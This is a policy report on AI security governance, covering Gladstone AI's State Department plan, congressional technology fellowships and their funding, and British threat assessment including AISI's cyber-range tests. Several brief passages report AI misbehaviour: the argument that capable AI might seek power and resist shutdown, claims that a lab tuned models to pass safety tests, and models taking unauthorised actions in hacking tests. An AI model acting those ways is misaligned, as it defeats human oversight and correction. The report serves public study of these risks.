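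Harris and colleagues argued that competition pushes the leading AI companies to spend on more capable models at the expense of safety and security. The two main dangers this creates are that hostile groups could turn the models into weapons, perhaps after stealing them, and that the companies could lose control of them. The argument about control is that, even without being designed to, a very capable system might try to gather power and resources, because these help with almost any goal, and might resist being switched off, because it could not reach its goal afterwards.

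### The five lines of effort

The plan groups its proposals into five "lines of effort", a military term for related tasks that serve a single aim.

1. **Interim safeguards.** Over one to three years, the executive branch would create an AI Observatory to follow the technology, impose temporary safety rules on developers, and set up a task force to oversee them. It would also control the supply of advanced chips and other things that developers need.
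2. **Preparedness.** Agencies would organise, train and plan for emergencies involving advanced AI.
3. **Research and standards.** The government would pay for safety research, including work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It would also write safety and security standards.
4. **Law.** Congress would create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to license developers. It would also establish criminal and civil liability for harm and define emergency powers.
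5. **International agreements.** The United States would seek safeguards in international law, an International AI Agency to check that countries kept to them, and joint supply controls with allies.

Gladstone's most drastic proposals concerned computing power and open models. According to TIME, it recommended that Congress outlaw training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, and that developers need permission to train above a lower threshold. It also wanted the government to "urgently" consider banning publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences. Greg Allen, an AI policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought the government was extremely unlikely to outlaw large training runs without an outside shock. Government policy at the time was to impose extra reporting and regulatory requirements on them.

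### Preparing for an AI emergency

The second line of effort is closest to the daily work of security agencies. Harris and colleagues observed that officials' understanding of advanced AI was uneven, and that a good response depends on planning, coordination and wide knowledge of the warning signs. They therefore proposed four measures.

The first was a set of interagency working groups to cover all five lines of effort. These would address a problem the founders had met in their early briefings, when each office assumed another was responsible.

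The plan also calls for heavy investment in teaching officials the technical basis of AI so that they can better understand its risks, TIME reported. Most of the Pentagon's AI courses instead teach staff to use AI tools.

The plan also called for an "indications and warnings" framework, in which intelligence analysts list the signs of an approaching threat in advance and then watch for them. Signs of a coming invasion might include fuel convoys and cancelled leave. Signs of an AI threat might include a sudden jump in a model's hacking ability or repeated attempts to break into a lab's network. The method works best when analysts have past cases to learn from. In 2024 they had none for the loss of control of a highly advanced system, so much of the list would have been informed guesswork.

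Finally, agencies would write contingency plans for particular scenarios, and these plans would affect regulation. If planners needed more time to prepare for a danger, regulators could set stricter limits on computing power. Gladstone's plan measures this time as an "AI breakout timeline", which is how long someone would take to match the best existing model by training a new one from scratch. Its worked example sets a target of 18 months to match GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, under worst-case assumptions.

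In its simplest form, the timeline is the computation that training requires divided by the computation an actor can perform each month. If training takes 180 units and the actor can perform 10 a month, the timeline is 18 months. If a better method cuts the requirement to 90 units, the timeline falls to nine months, and regulators have to halve the actor's computing power to bring it back to 18.

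### The guide for Congress

On June 6, 2024, Gladstone AI began a series of briefings called "Safety Forward" with a national security policy guide for Congress. The guide condensed the State Department plan into three main requests.

The firm wanted tiered licences for model developers, hardware suppliers and data centre operators, and a liability system covering accidents, reckless development and deliberate misuse. It also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers at AI labs, so that researchers could raise serious safety concerns without being punished. It said Congress should hold open hearings on licensing and liability, and hear from the whistleblowers.

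The guide's general principle was stricter than any of these. Developers normally train a powerful model and then test it for dangers. Gladstone called this backward and argued that developers should show with high confidence that a model would be safe and secure before they began to develop it.

A company probably could not have done that in 2024. The State Department plan warned against relying on safety tests because they can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model has none. Jeremie Harris also told GZERO that nobody yet had the technical means to ensure control of AGI-level systems. If Congress had applied the principle strictly to the most advanced models, it would probably have stopped their development until researchers found a new kind of evidence.

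### What became of the proposals

Testing and monitoring have advanced the most. The Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, does some of the work proposed for the AI Observatory. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese models, one of them jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. The public record does not yet show how agencies use the findings when they buy software or protect infrastructure. Joint testing by two countries also falls far short of an international agency that can check compliance.

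The federal government also has an AI task force, though CISA is not a member. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to add AI to its cybersecurity courses, a narrower step than the education Gladstone proposed for officials across the government.

The bureau that commissioned the plan later offered funding for related work. The U.S. Department of State's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* offered $2 million, with applications due by May 31, 2024. Another notice that year, *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, offered $4 million for work on AI models that deal with molecules. The timing is consistent with Gladstone having influenced the bureau, but the bureau may already have been considering both programmes.

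In the House, Representative Brad Sherman has proposed grants and a NIST programme to develop ways of monitoring AI systems for signs such as self-preservation and self-replication. The bill, described in his office's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, would support both the safety research and the work on warning signs that Gladstone wanted.

Regulation has come mainly from the states. California passed the first law requiring frontier AI companies to disclose safety information about catastrophic risks, Fortune (2025) reported, when a federal law seemed unlikely. The law also protects whistleblowers, one of the guide's three requests. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Those fines enforce duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, whereas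 Gladstone wanted developers to need a licence and be liable for the damage itself. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so they don't give it the power to license developers or hold them liable.

Chip controls grew stricter and then looser. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework proposing unprecedented rules on access to computing power worldwide. It angered allies, whose help Gladstone's plan had counted on. President Trump rescinded it and began promoting American AI technology abroad, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. Federal policy on open models is now the opposite of what Gladstone proposed. The White House's July 2025 action plan encourages developers to release open-weight models, on the grounds that the United States should lead in them, as CSET explained.

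### Evidence and anonymous sources

Many early critics objected that the plan depended on AGI, which did not exist and which some experts thought impossible. Krietzberg (2024), in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, pointed out that Gladstone had partly conceded this, acknowledging in its plan that there was "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely. Gladstone based its case on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw both hype and real threats in the plan. He liked its proposals for lab security but thought AGI was still a long way off.

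Since then, Fortune (2026) has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions during hacking tests. People who worry about loss of control can now point to real incidents at leading companies, although a model that breaks the rules of a test is not the uncontrollable AGI of Gladstone's scenario.

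Gladstone's most alarming claims about the labs came from unnamed people. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* described several of these claims. One person complained of a lax approach to safety at a lab that did not want to slow down. Another worried that a lab expected AGI soon but had no adequate way to contain it. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one lab's practices believed the lab was adjusting its models to pass safety tests. Gladstone did not name the labs either, so readers cannot tell whether the complaints concern one badly run company or the whole industry.

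Jeremie Harris explained that many of these people expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they spoke publicly. That is a good reason to keep them anonymous, but it makes their claims impossible to check. Some lab employees have since signed their names to similar concerns. In July 2026, Fortune reported that more than 1,300 people at frontier labs, including senior researchers, had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. The letter makes it more believable that Gladstone's sources were sincere and had colleagues who agreed with them, but it cannot confirm what those sources said about particular labs in 2023.

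The plan's best-known numbers have a similar weakness. Gladstone asked technical staff at frontier labs for the chance that AI would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and the answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone described these estimates in the plan as informal and probably biased, according to Egan. Edouard Harris later disclosed that the team had asked only "5-10" people and that the 20% figure was something of an outlier. This small sample is a better reason to ignore the numbers than the lack of such a disaster in 2024, since even a 20% risk would have left an 80% chance of a safe year.

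Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, agreed with most of the report's picture of the labs but thought it would not persuade an informed sceptic. It could still be useful to people new to the subject, as many of the officials Gladstone briefed were, because they might take the arguments more seriously in a government-backed document.

### Computing limits and open models

Mowshowitz also thought the plan's limits on computing power were too strict. Edouard Harris replied that the numbers were only examples, meant to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of thresholds. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but warned that people would treat the examples as proposals.

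The plan's example limits were risky choices. One, reported by TIME, was just above the computing power used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. If Congress had written that limit into law and nobody had raised it, the leading models of 2026 would be illegal to train. The plan did allow the new agency to raise the limit once developers had shown that the most advanced models were safe.

Commenters on the review raised the opposite problem, that a fixed limit protects the public less each year because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computing power. A legal limit would also give researchers a strong reason to look for such methods. According to TIME, Gladstone had already acknowledged in its plan that limits on computing power might eventually become impractical, and had suggested that the agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes training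 more efficient. It conceded that this could hurt American industry and might not work.

The case against open models is that a company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, and users can then cheaply remove the model's safeguards or train it for a harmful purpose. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the team had spent a lot of time looking for alternatives to a ban. Allen sympathised but asked whether open-source developers would move to Europe, where American law would not stop them. A ban in one country would also do nothing about weights published elsewhere. CAISI now tests Chinese models, which suggests how much that matters.

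### Selling training and describing the threat

Gladstone sells training to the government, and its plan advised the government to spend heavily on training. Officials are likely to buy more if they take the threat more seriously. The advice may still be right, and Wasil and colleagues, who studied emergency preparedness the same year, also wanted more training. But an agency should be careful about letting one firm describe a danger, propose the remedy and supply it.

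In its press release, Gladstone AI presented its funding as a safeguard, describing itself as a for-profit company with "primarily government revenue" that avoids venture capital and donors. This keeps it independent of AI companies and campaign funders, but it depends on the agencies it advises for revenue.

However, Gladstone also has a financial reason not to exaggerate the threat. It sells AI products, and a government too frightened to use AI would be less likely to buy them. The company says it was the first to deliver an application powered by GPT-4 to the Air Force. The brothers say they were sceptical of regulation when they began and changed their minds after talking to lab employees. An agency could reduce this conflict of interest by asking one supplier to assess the threat and another to teach the course.

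### The authors since 2024

Beall had left Gladstone to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC, which is a campaign group that can raise unlimited money to influence elections. It launched on March 11, 2024, the day the plan became public. TIME reported that the group wanted to make AI safety a major issue in that year's elections and to see a law passed by the end of the year. It did not disclose its funding commitments. The timing gave critics a reason to see the plan as the start of a campaign, even though Beall had worked on it under a government contract. In 2026, he was still speaking about AI and took part in a roundtable.

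Gladstone has continued to work for the Air Force. In June 2025 it won a three-year contract, capped at just under $5 million, to modernise flight testing with AI. The competition was open but drew a single bid, according to HigherGov's *FA930125D0005* (2025). Federal Compass' *Air Force Award* shows that the Air Force had placed two orders worth $720,000 by the end of January 2026, and it still classes most of the firm's work as education and training.

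Edouard Harris saw a large change in government attitudes between 2023 and 2025. In the 2025 comment, he recalled fierce resistance behind the scenes to using the word "extinction", and even "AGI", in the State Department plan. By the time of the comment, he wrote, entire offices took AGI seriously. He gave most of the credit to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which he said everyone in the relevant circles had read by the end of that year.

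Harris also said that some officials in important posts were not reading SemiAnalysis, a specialist newsletter on chips and AI, because they would have had to pay for it themselves. Federal employees generally cannot accept gifts worth more than $20, so the publisher could not give them a subscription.

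## Fellowships that place technical experts in Congress and agencies

Outside organisations can pay for a full-time adviser in a senator's office through a fellowship, even though gift rules may stop a federal employee from accepting a newsletter subscription. A fellow joins a legislator's staff, a committee or an agency for a fixed term, often about a year, and does much the same work as permanent staff. These fellowships have existed for decades and cover many fields besides AI. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists sponsors such as the American Chemical Society and a nutritionists' foundation.

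Congress is short of people who understand AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, described aides who came for help after being told only that their boss wanted "to do something on AI". According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Congress once had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) now has a technology team of more than 100 people, but it does not fully replace the old office. House offices also lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015, according to Brookings Institution figures cited in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

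### A year with TechCongress

TechCongress has placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress since 2015, including 15 in January 2026, according to *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* by Khan, who manages the program's recruitment.

Applicants to TechCongress write two essays and a policy memo, and send a résumé without their name or photograph so that the first reviewers do not know who they are. Candidates who pass this stage have a 20-minute interview and then a 45-minute one, and TechCongress checks their references before making offers. The process takes eight to ten weeks, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Fellows must understand how technology works and be able to explain it to people who don't, but they do not need a computer science degree.

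Many fellows have never worked in government, so the first three weeks introduce them to Congress. They learn how a bill moves through each chamber, how committees divide their work, and how to write memos and oversight letters. They also visit universities, campaign groups and technology companies to hear different views on the same problems.

Fellows spend the next three weeks finding a host. TechCongress arranges meetings with interested offices and gives advice, but the fellows do most of the searching. TechCongress says every fellow so far has found a place. Fellows don't need a security clearance, though TechCongress warns that committees that require one may be reluctant to take them. Fellows are therefore probably more useful for public bills and hearings than for judging secret evidence about AI threats. Some still work on security. Ilona Bodnar, a data scientist in the 2025 group,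 joined the minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee to work on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*.

A fellow reports to a senior staff member in the office. The work includes reading bills, meeting interest groups, preparing hearings and sometimes writing legislation. TechCongress pays fellows, who must first sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest. It asks about past, present and planned activities, board memberships and sources of money, including those of the fellow's partner.

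About a third of fellows stay in government when the programme ends. Another third go to think tanks and civil society groups, and the rest return to industry, usually in jobs that involve more policy work.

### How Horizon differs

The Horizon Institute for Public Service focuses on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, while TechCongress also recruits people for subjects such as energy and digital benefits. Horizon places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives Horizon's terms for 2027.

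| | TechCongress | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Three weeks at the start of the fellowship | Three months, part-time and mostly online, before it starts |
| Time to find a host | Three weeks | Two months |
| Length | 10 or 12 months, with a short optional extension | 6 months for junior fellows; 12 months for others, with a possible second term |
| Yearly pay | About $73,500 early in a career and $96,750 in mid-career (2026) | $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows (2027) |

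Horizon's fellows can keep their old jobs during training, which lowers the risk of applying. Horizon pays senior fellows about twice what TechCongress pays mid-career fellows, so it has a better chance of attracting experienced engineers, although AI companies can still pay far more. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks. At every level, Horizon pays the salary and the host directs the work, much as at TechCongress.

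The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing another 35 in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. That year it also launched the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, a faster programme that places experienced people only in the executive branch. The White House had just given several agencies new work on AI security, and some were short of staff to do it. CISA had lost about a third of its workforce in a year, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

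The government is also building its own supply of experts. In a 2026 memorandum, the president told the Office of Personnel Management to create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of vetted outsiders whom agencies can call on. The president also made the Director of National Intelligence one of the leaders of a new AI curriculum for national security staff.

### The Federation of American Scientists' AI safety fellows

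The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, runs a fellowship whose fellows stay in their own jobs rather than moving into a government office. They spend about five hours a week trying to get one policy idea adopted. More than 3,700 people applied, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. FAS launched the latest AI safety group in the summer of 2026, after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model and OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

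The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) runs the *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, which offers $5,000 for the period from September 30, 2026 to February 28, 2027. Each fellow must publish a policy memo that identifies a specific danger from frontier AI, proposes a practical remedy and explains how to win over the officials who could carry it out. The most specific and actionable memo and plan may earn another $1,000. FAS provides training, an editor, a mentor and introductions to useful people. Fellows are due to present their memos to policymakers in Washington in the last week of February 2027.

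One memo concerns a 2026 executive order under which agencies secretly test the hacking abilities of new AI models. It objects that the NSA helps set the tests and its director then decides which models have crossed the threshold. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests and report to the agencies, though the NSA director would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing the companies that get early access to the most powerful models. The memo suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for testing in the first year.

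That is detailed enough for a congressional aide to turn into a draft provision. Its weak point is the independence of the testers. The centres don't depend on AI companies for money, but the Pentagon sponsors them, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. They could catch technical mistakes but might find it harder to contradict the NSA.

### Short courses for policy staff

Short courses teach people who already work in government or policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* was an eight-week, part-time course for 20 conservative policy professionals that ran from May 29 to July 24, 2026, according to its web page. Earlier groups included congressional and administration staff. Hammond told Transformer that the shortage of technical talent was worse on the right.

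The course, now renamed, covers national security along with AI basics, energy, chips and competition with China, jobs, and child safety. It gives participants some contact with national security practitioners. The speakers listed in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* include Alexei Bulazel, a cyber official at the National Security Council, and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military.

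FAI also helps run a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI holds a yearly boot camp for congressional staff. Courses like these can teach aides which questions to ask, but they don't add staff to an office with time to pursue them.

### The dispute over who pays

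In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy's main backers were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. It had also supported other groups in effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe.

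*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer prepare AI legislation, each had a fellow paid in this way. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately.

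Much of the money went through Horizon, which had received $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy to get started. Horizon has since told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows hold a wide range of political views, and that hosts alone decide what fellows do. It says it does not screen applicants for their opinions. A person close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and a few have published essays against its more apocalyptic claims. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

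The party figures make it unlikely that Horizon works for one side in Congress. They are weaker evidence on whether it favours a particular view of AI, because people in both parties worry about catastrophic risk. Horizon could also influence policy without instructing any fellow. People who apply for an AI fellowship probably think AI matters a great deal, and an office that employs one may spend more time on the subject.

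Tim Stretton of POGO made a different complaint, that the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress to write the laws that govern it. This doesn't fit Horizon very well, because many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China, which reduce sales for the American chipmaker Nvidia.

In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) sent six AI fellows to the Senate. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists Microsoft, Meta and Google among their former employers. AAAS acknowledged that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the programme's funding, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Senators Heinrich and Rounds also took one of these fellows each, so their offices had help from people with quite different backers.

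### What the ethics rules cover

Lazzaro traced the legal basis for outside salaries to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. House rules generally forbid members to accept private money or free services for official work, but they make an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. A fellow's work may not benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, except through what the fellow learns. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) gives the example of a drug company's scientist, who may spend a year with the Science Committee on the company's salary if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

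The Senate bars fellows from working on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them, and tells offices to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. Fellows must sign an agreement to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Their supervisors must report who pays them and how much.

These rules are much easier to apply to a company than to a foundation that wants a particular policy but makes no money from it. A fellow whose salary came from OpenAI should not draft a licensing system for AI models. Horizon can say that no AI bill benefits it, because it has no policy position, but a donor behind it may care a great deal about the result. POGO found that fellows could name the organisation running their programme on the disclosure form without naming its donors, and that no rule required them to name the donors.

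Enforcement has also been poor. POGO compared the Senate's files with a list of 230 AAAS placements between 2008 and 2018 and found both required forms for only 30% of the fellows, and for 50% in the 2017–18 fellowship year. The House required no disclosure, and its manual says the House technically cannot enforce its rules against people it does not employ. The manual recommends that offices get fellows to agree to behave properly.

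POGO's figures are old and cover scientists in general, so they don't show how well today's AI fellows comply. POGO also sends its own fellows to Congress, publishes what it pays them, and limits its contact with them to employment matters. Other sponsors could do the same without waiting for Congress to act.

### Money since 2023

Horizon has become a funder as well as an employer. It received $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, according to tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The largest amount, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, another organisation run by Moskovitz and his wife. Horizon has given $544,000 to FAS, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. These grants make it harder to treat the four organisations as independent of one another, though they don't show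 that Horizon controls the other three's programmes.

AI companies have meanwhile expanded other ways to reach Congress. Transformer reported that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, though only part of that concerned AI. Groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate are also spending on the 2026 elections. One network, Public First, had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

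Companies also educate staff directly. In May 2026 the nonprofit arm of a technology trade group flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with companies such as Google, Nvidia and Dell. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the travellers included senior lawyers from the subcommittee responsible for AI. Four days after they returned, two House members released a 269-page draft bill that would require large AI developers to undergo safety audits and stop states from passing new AI rules for three years. The draft was too long to have been written in four days, so the trip is unlikely to explain much of it, but it could have more effect on the revisions.

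A fellowship gives a sponsor's chosen expert far more time in an office than a three-day trip does. The public benefits because the fellow works under the office's supervision and may learn enough to question what companies say. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, broadly welcomed private fellowships but asked why Congress did not hire the experts itself. Transformer reported an estimate by FAI's Zach Graves that a new Office of Technology Assessment would cost close to $100 million a year.

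### Do fellows change the law?

The programmes' best evidence is about fellows' careers. Horizon says that over 90% of its former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. TechCongress reports that a third stay in government, but the figures are not comparable because Horizon's wording could include a job at a think tank. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, found that every fellow interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge still thought it too early to judge the effect on careers. People who apply for these fellowships already want to work in policy, and some would have found another way in. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would better show how much difference the programmes made.

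There is less evidence about fellows' effect on bills. TechCongress tells applicants that it is "honestly rare" for a fellow to get legislation passed. An early-career fellow who serves from January to October has less than nine months in an office after training and finding a host, and many bills take longer than that.

Fellows help to write bills. Regitsky, a science fellow, told Johnson about working on every part of a 2019 clean energy bill for Senator Tina Smith, from consulting more than 50 groups to finding cosponsors. POGO documented a case in which a fellow's sponsor stood to gain from the bill. In 2016 Benjamin Reinke, whom the American Nuclear Society paid $60,000, worked on a large energy bill for a Senate committee while the society lobbied for nuclear provisions that became part of it. Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked Reinke by name when the bill passed the Senate. The bill never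 became law, and the public record does not show which sections Reinke worked on.

In AI, the most suggestive case of a fellow's influence is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in August 2025 after hosting a Horizon fellow. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips, and legislators added it to the Senate's version of the annual defence act. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Even if the fellow drafted it, Banks had his own reasons to introduce it, since he had already written letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren about Nvidia's dealings with China. A fellow is more likely to influence details, such as which chips a bill covers, and an outsider would need to see the successive drafts to detect that influence.

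## How Britain and the United States assess AI threats: intelligence estimates, model tests and exercises

A congressional fellow who drafts a bill on AI threats has to rely on others to judge how serious those threats are. Britain and the United States assess them in three ways. Intelligence analysts estimate what attackers will probably do over the next few years, technical staff test what a model can do now, and officials talk through an invented crisis in a tabletop exercise to see whether they could handle a real one.

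### An intelligence estimate of AI and hacking

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes regular estimates of the threat from hackers. One of these, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, looked two years ahead in January 2024. Its successor, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out on May 7, 2025. According to Tech Monitor, the cabinet minister Pat McFadden told the NCSC's conference that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment".

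The analysts combined secret intelligence with academic research, public sources and information from companies. They did not say which sources supported each judgement, so a member of Parliament who doubts a judgement cannot check the evidence behind it. They covered only break-ins to computer systems and left out propaganda, biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

British intelligence analysts express probability in a fixed set of terms, so that every reader will understand "likely" in the same way. Their scale, the probability yardstick, gives each term a numerical range. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, saw the need for fixed terms in 1951, when he asked colleagues what odds they had meant by a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

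| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The NCSC thought it almost certain that AI would keep making break-ins more effective, and so more frequent and intense. It expected attackers to improve existing methods, such as researching a victim or writing deceptive messages, more than to invent new ones. It thought the most important change was highly likely to be in finding and exploiting software flaws. Attackers were already using some flaws within days of their disclosure, and AI would almost certainly shorten that time. The NCSC judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 because skilled people would still have to take part.

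By late 2026, the judgement about existing methods looked sound. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software written for security testers, often with cheap open models, and the agency found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

It is harder to say whether attacks became more frequent. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that the agency rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026, out of 1,831 reports. The agency had counted 204 in its previous review. On that measure, serious attacks fell in the year after the estimate, unless the agency changed how it counts them.

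The rise that the NCSC reported in November began after that year ended. Even at the start of November, experts had not seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws that software makers were finding and fixing, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Both statements could be true if attackers were switching to AI without yet attacking much more often.

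The judgement about full automation has held up least well. On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended test network without human help. The network was artificial and had no human defenders, so this was not quite the event that the NCSC had called unlikely. The analysts had also allowed a chance of roughly one in three or four and warned that "technical surprise is likely". But many readers probably took "unlikely" to mean they could ignore the possibility until 2027.

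Some of the other judgements could not be proved wrong. The NCSC thought that keeping pace with frontier AI would "almost certainly be critical" to security for a decade, which is good advice but a weak forecast. It also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027, but only if defences lagged or stayed the same.

The NCSC has since published a new estimate, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. In its 2026 annual review, the agency judged it highly likely that by 2028 criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on essential services, locking up an operator's data or systems until the operator paid. It also expected China and Russia to use AI routinely in their hacking.

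These judgements come from an agency that also runs programmes to deal with the threat. The government has given £70 million to a new NCSC centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. Ministers also plan to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. Martin noted that the NCSC had publicly called a year earlier for a "strategic policy agenda" on insecure technology. The consultation fits that request, but the agency's complaint was about how companies sell software, a problem that long predates AI.

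### How Britain built a testing institute

In early 2023 the British government had almost nobody who could test a frontier model. In June it put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. He reported in September that the department overseeing the taskforce had employed only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived.

He recruited academics, including Yarin Gal from Oxford and David Krueger from Cambridge, and brought in outside groups such as ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities. His advisory board included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano as well as the director of GCHQ. The taskforce became AISI that November. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind to lead its research, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI to be its chief technology officer.

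AISI could not have started so quickly with career civil servants. But testers hired from AI companies may have friends there or hope to go back. AISI reduces the risk of bias somewhat by publishing many of its methods and results, so other researchers can look for mistakes.

No British law requires companies to provide their models for testing. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, and AISI has relied on voluntary arrangements since. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

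The kind of access testers get matters as much as when they get it. If they have only the version that customers will use, the model may refuse a hacking task, which shows that the safeguard worked but not whether the model could have done the task. That ability matters because a thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguard. For some tests, AISI therefore needs a version with the safeguards turned off, which only the developer can supply.

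### From a test to official advice

AISI used such versions in its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the NCSC helped review its security design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

Each model started with a connection to the network but no password. It had to obtain the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research section, which would give it control of the Windows computers there. AISI had not planted a route, so the model had to work out its own. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools.

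AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In April, the hardest range that any model had completed was a small, weakly defended company network.

Zorz wrote that the technical report lists many caveats. The network had automatic protection but no staff watching for intruders, and one important Windows defence was switched off because it did not work well in the simulation. Unlike most companies' networks, the network was small and did not use cloud services. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended. But a person guiding the model, or a larger budget, could have produced better results.

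AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff can take results to ministers. It is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. It works with the NCSC to interpret what the results of hacking tests mean for defenders, and the NCSC can add knowledge of real attackers that tests cannot provide.

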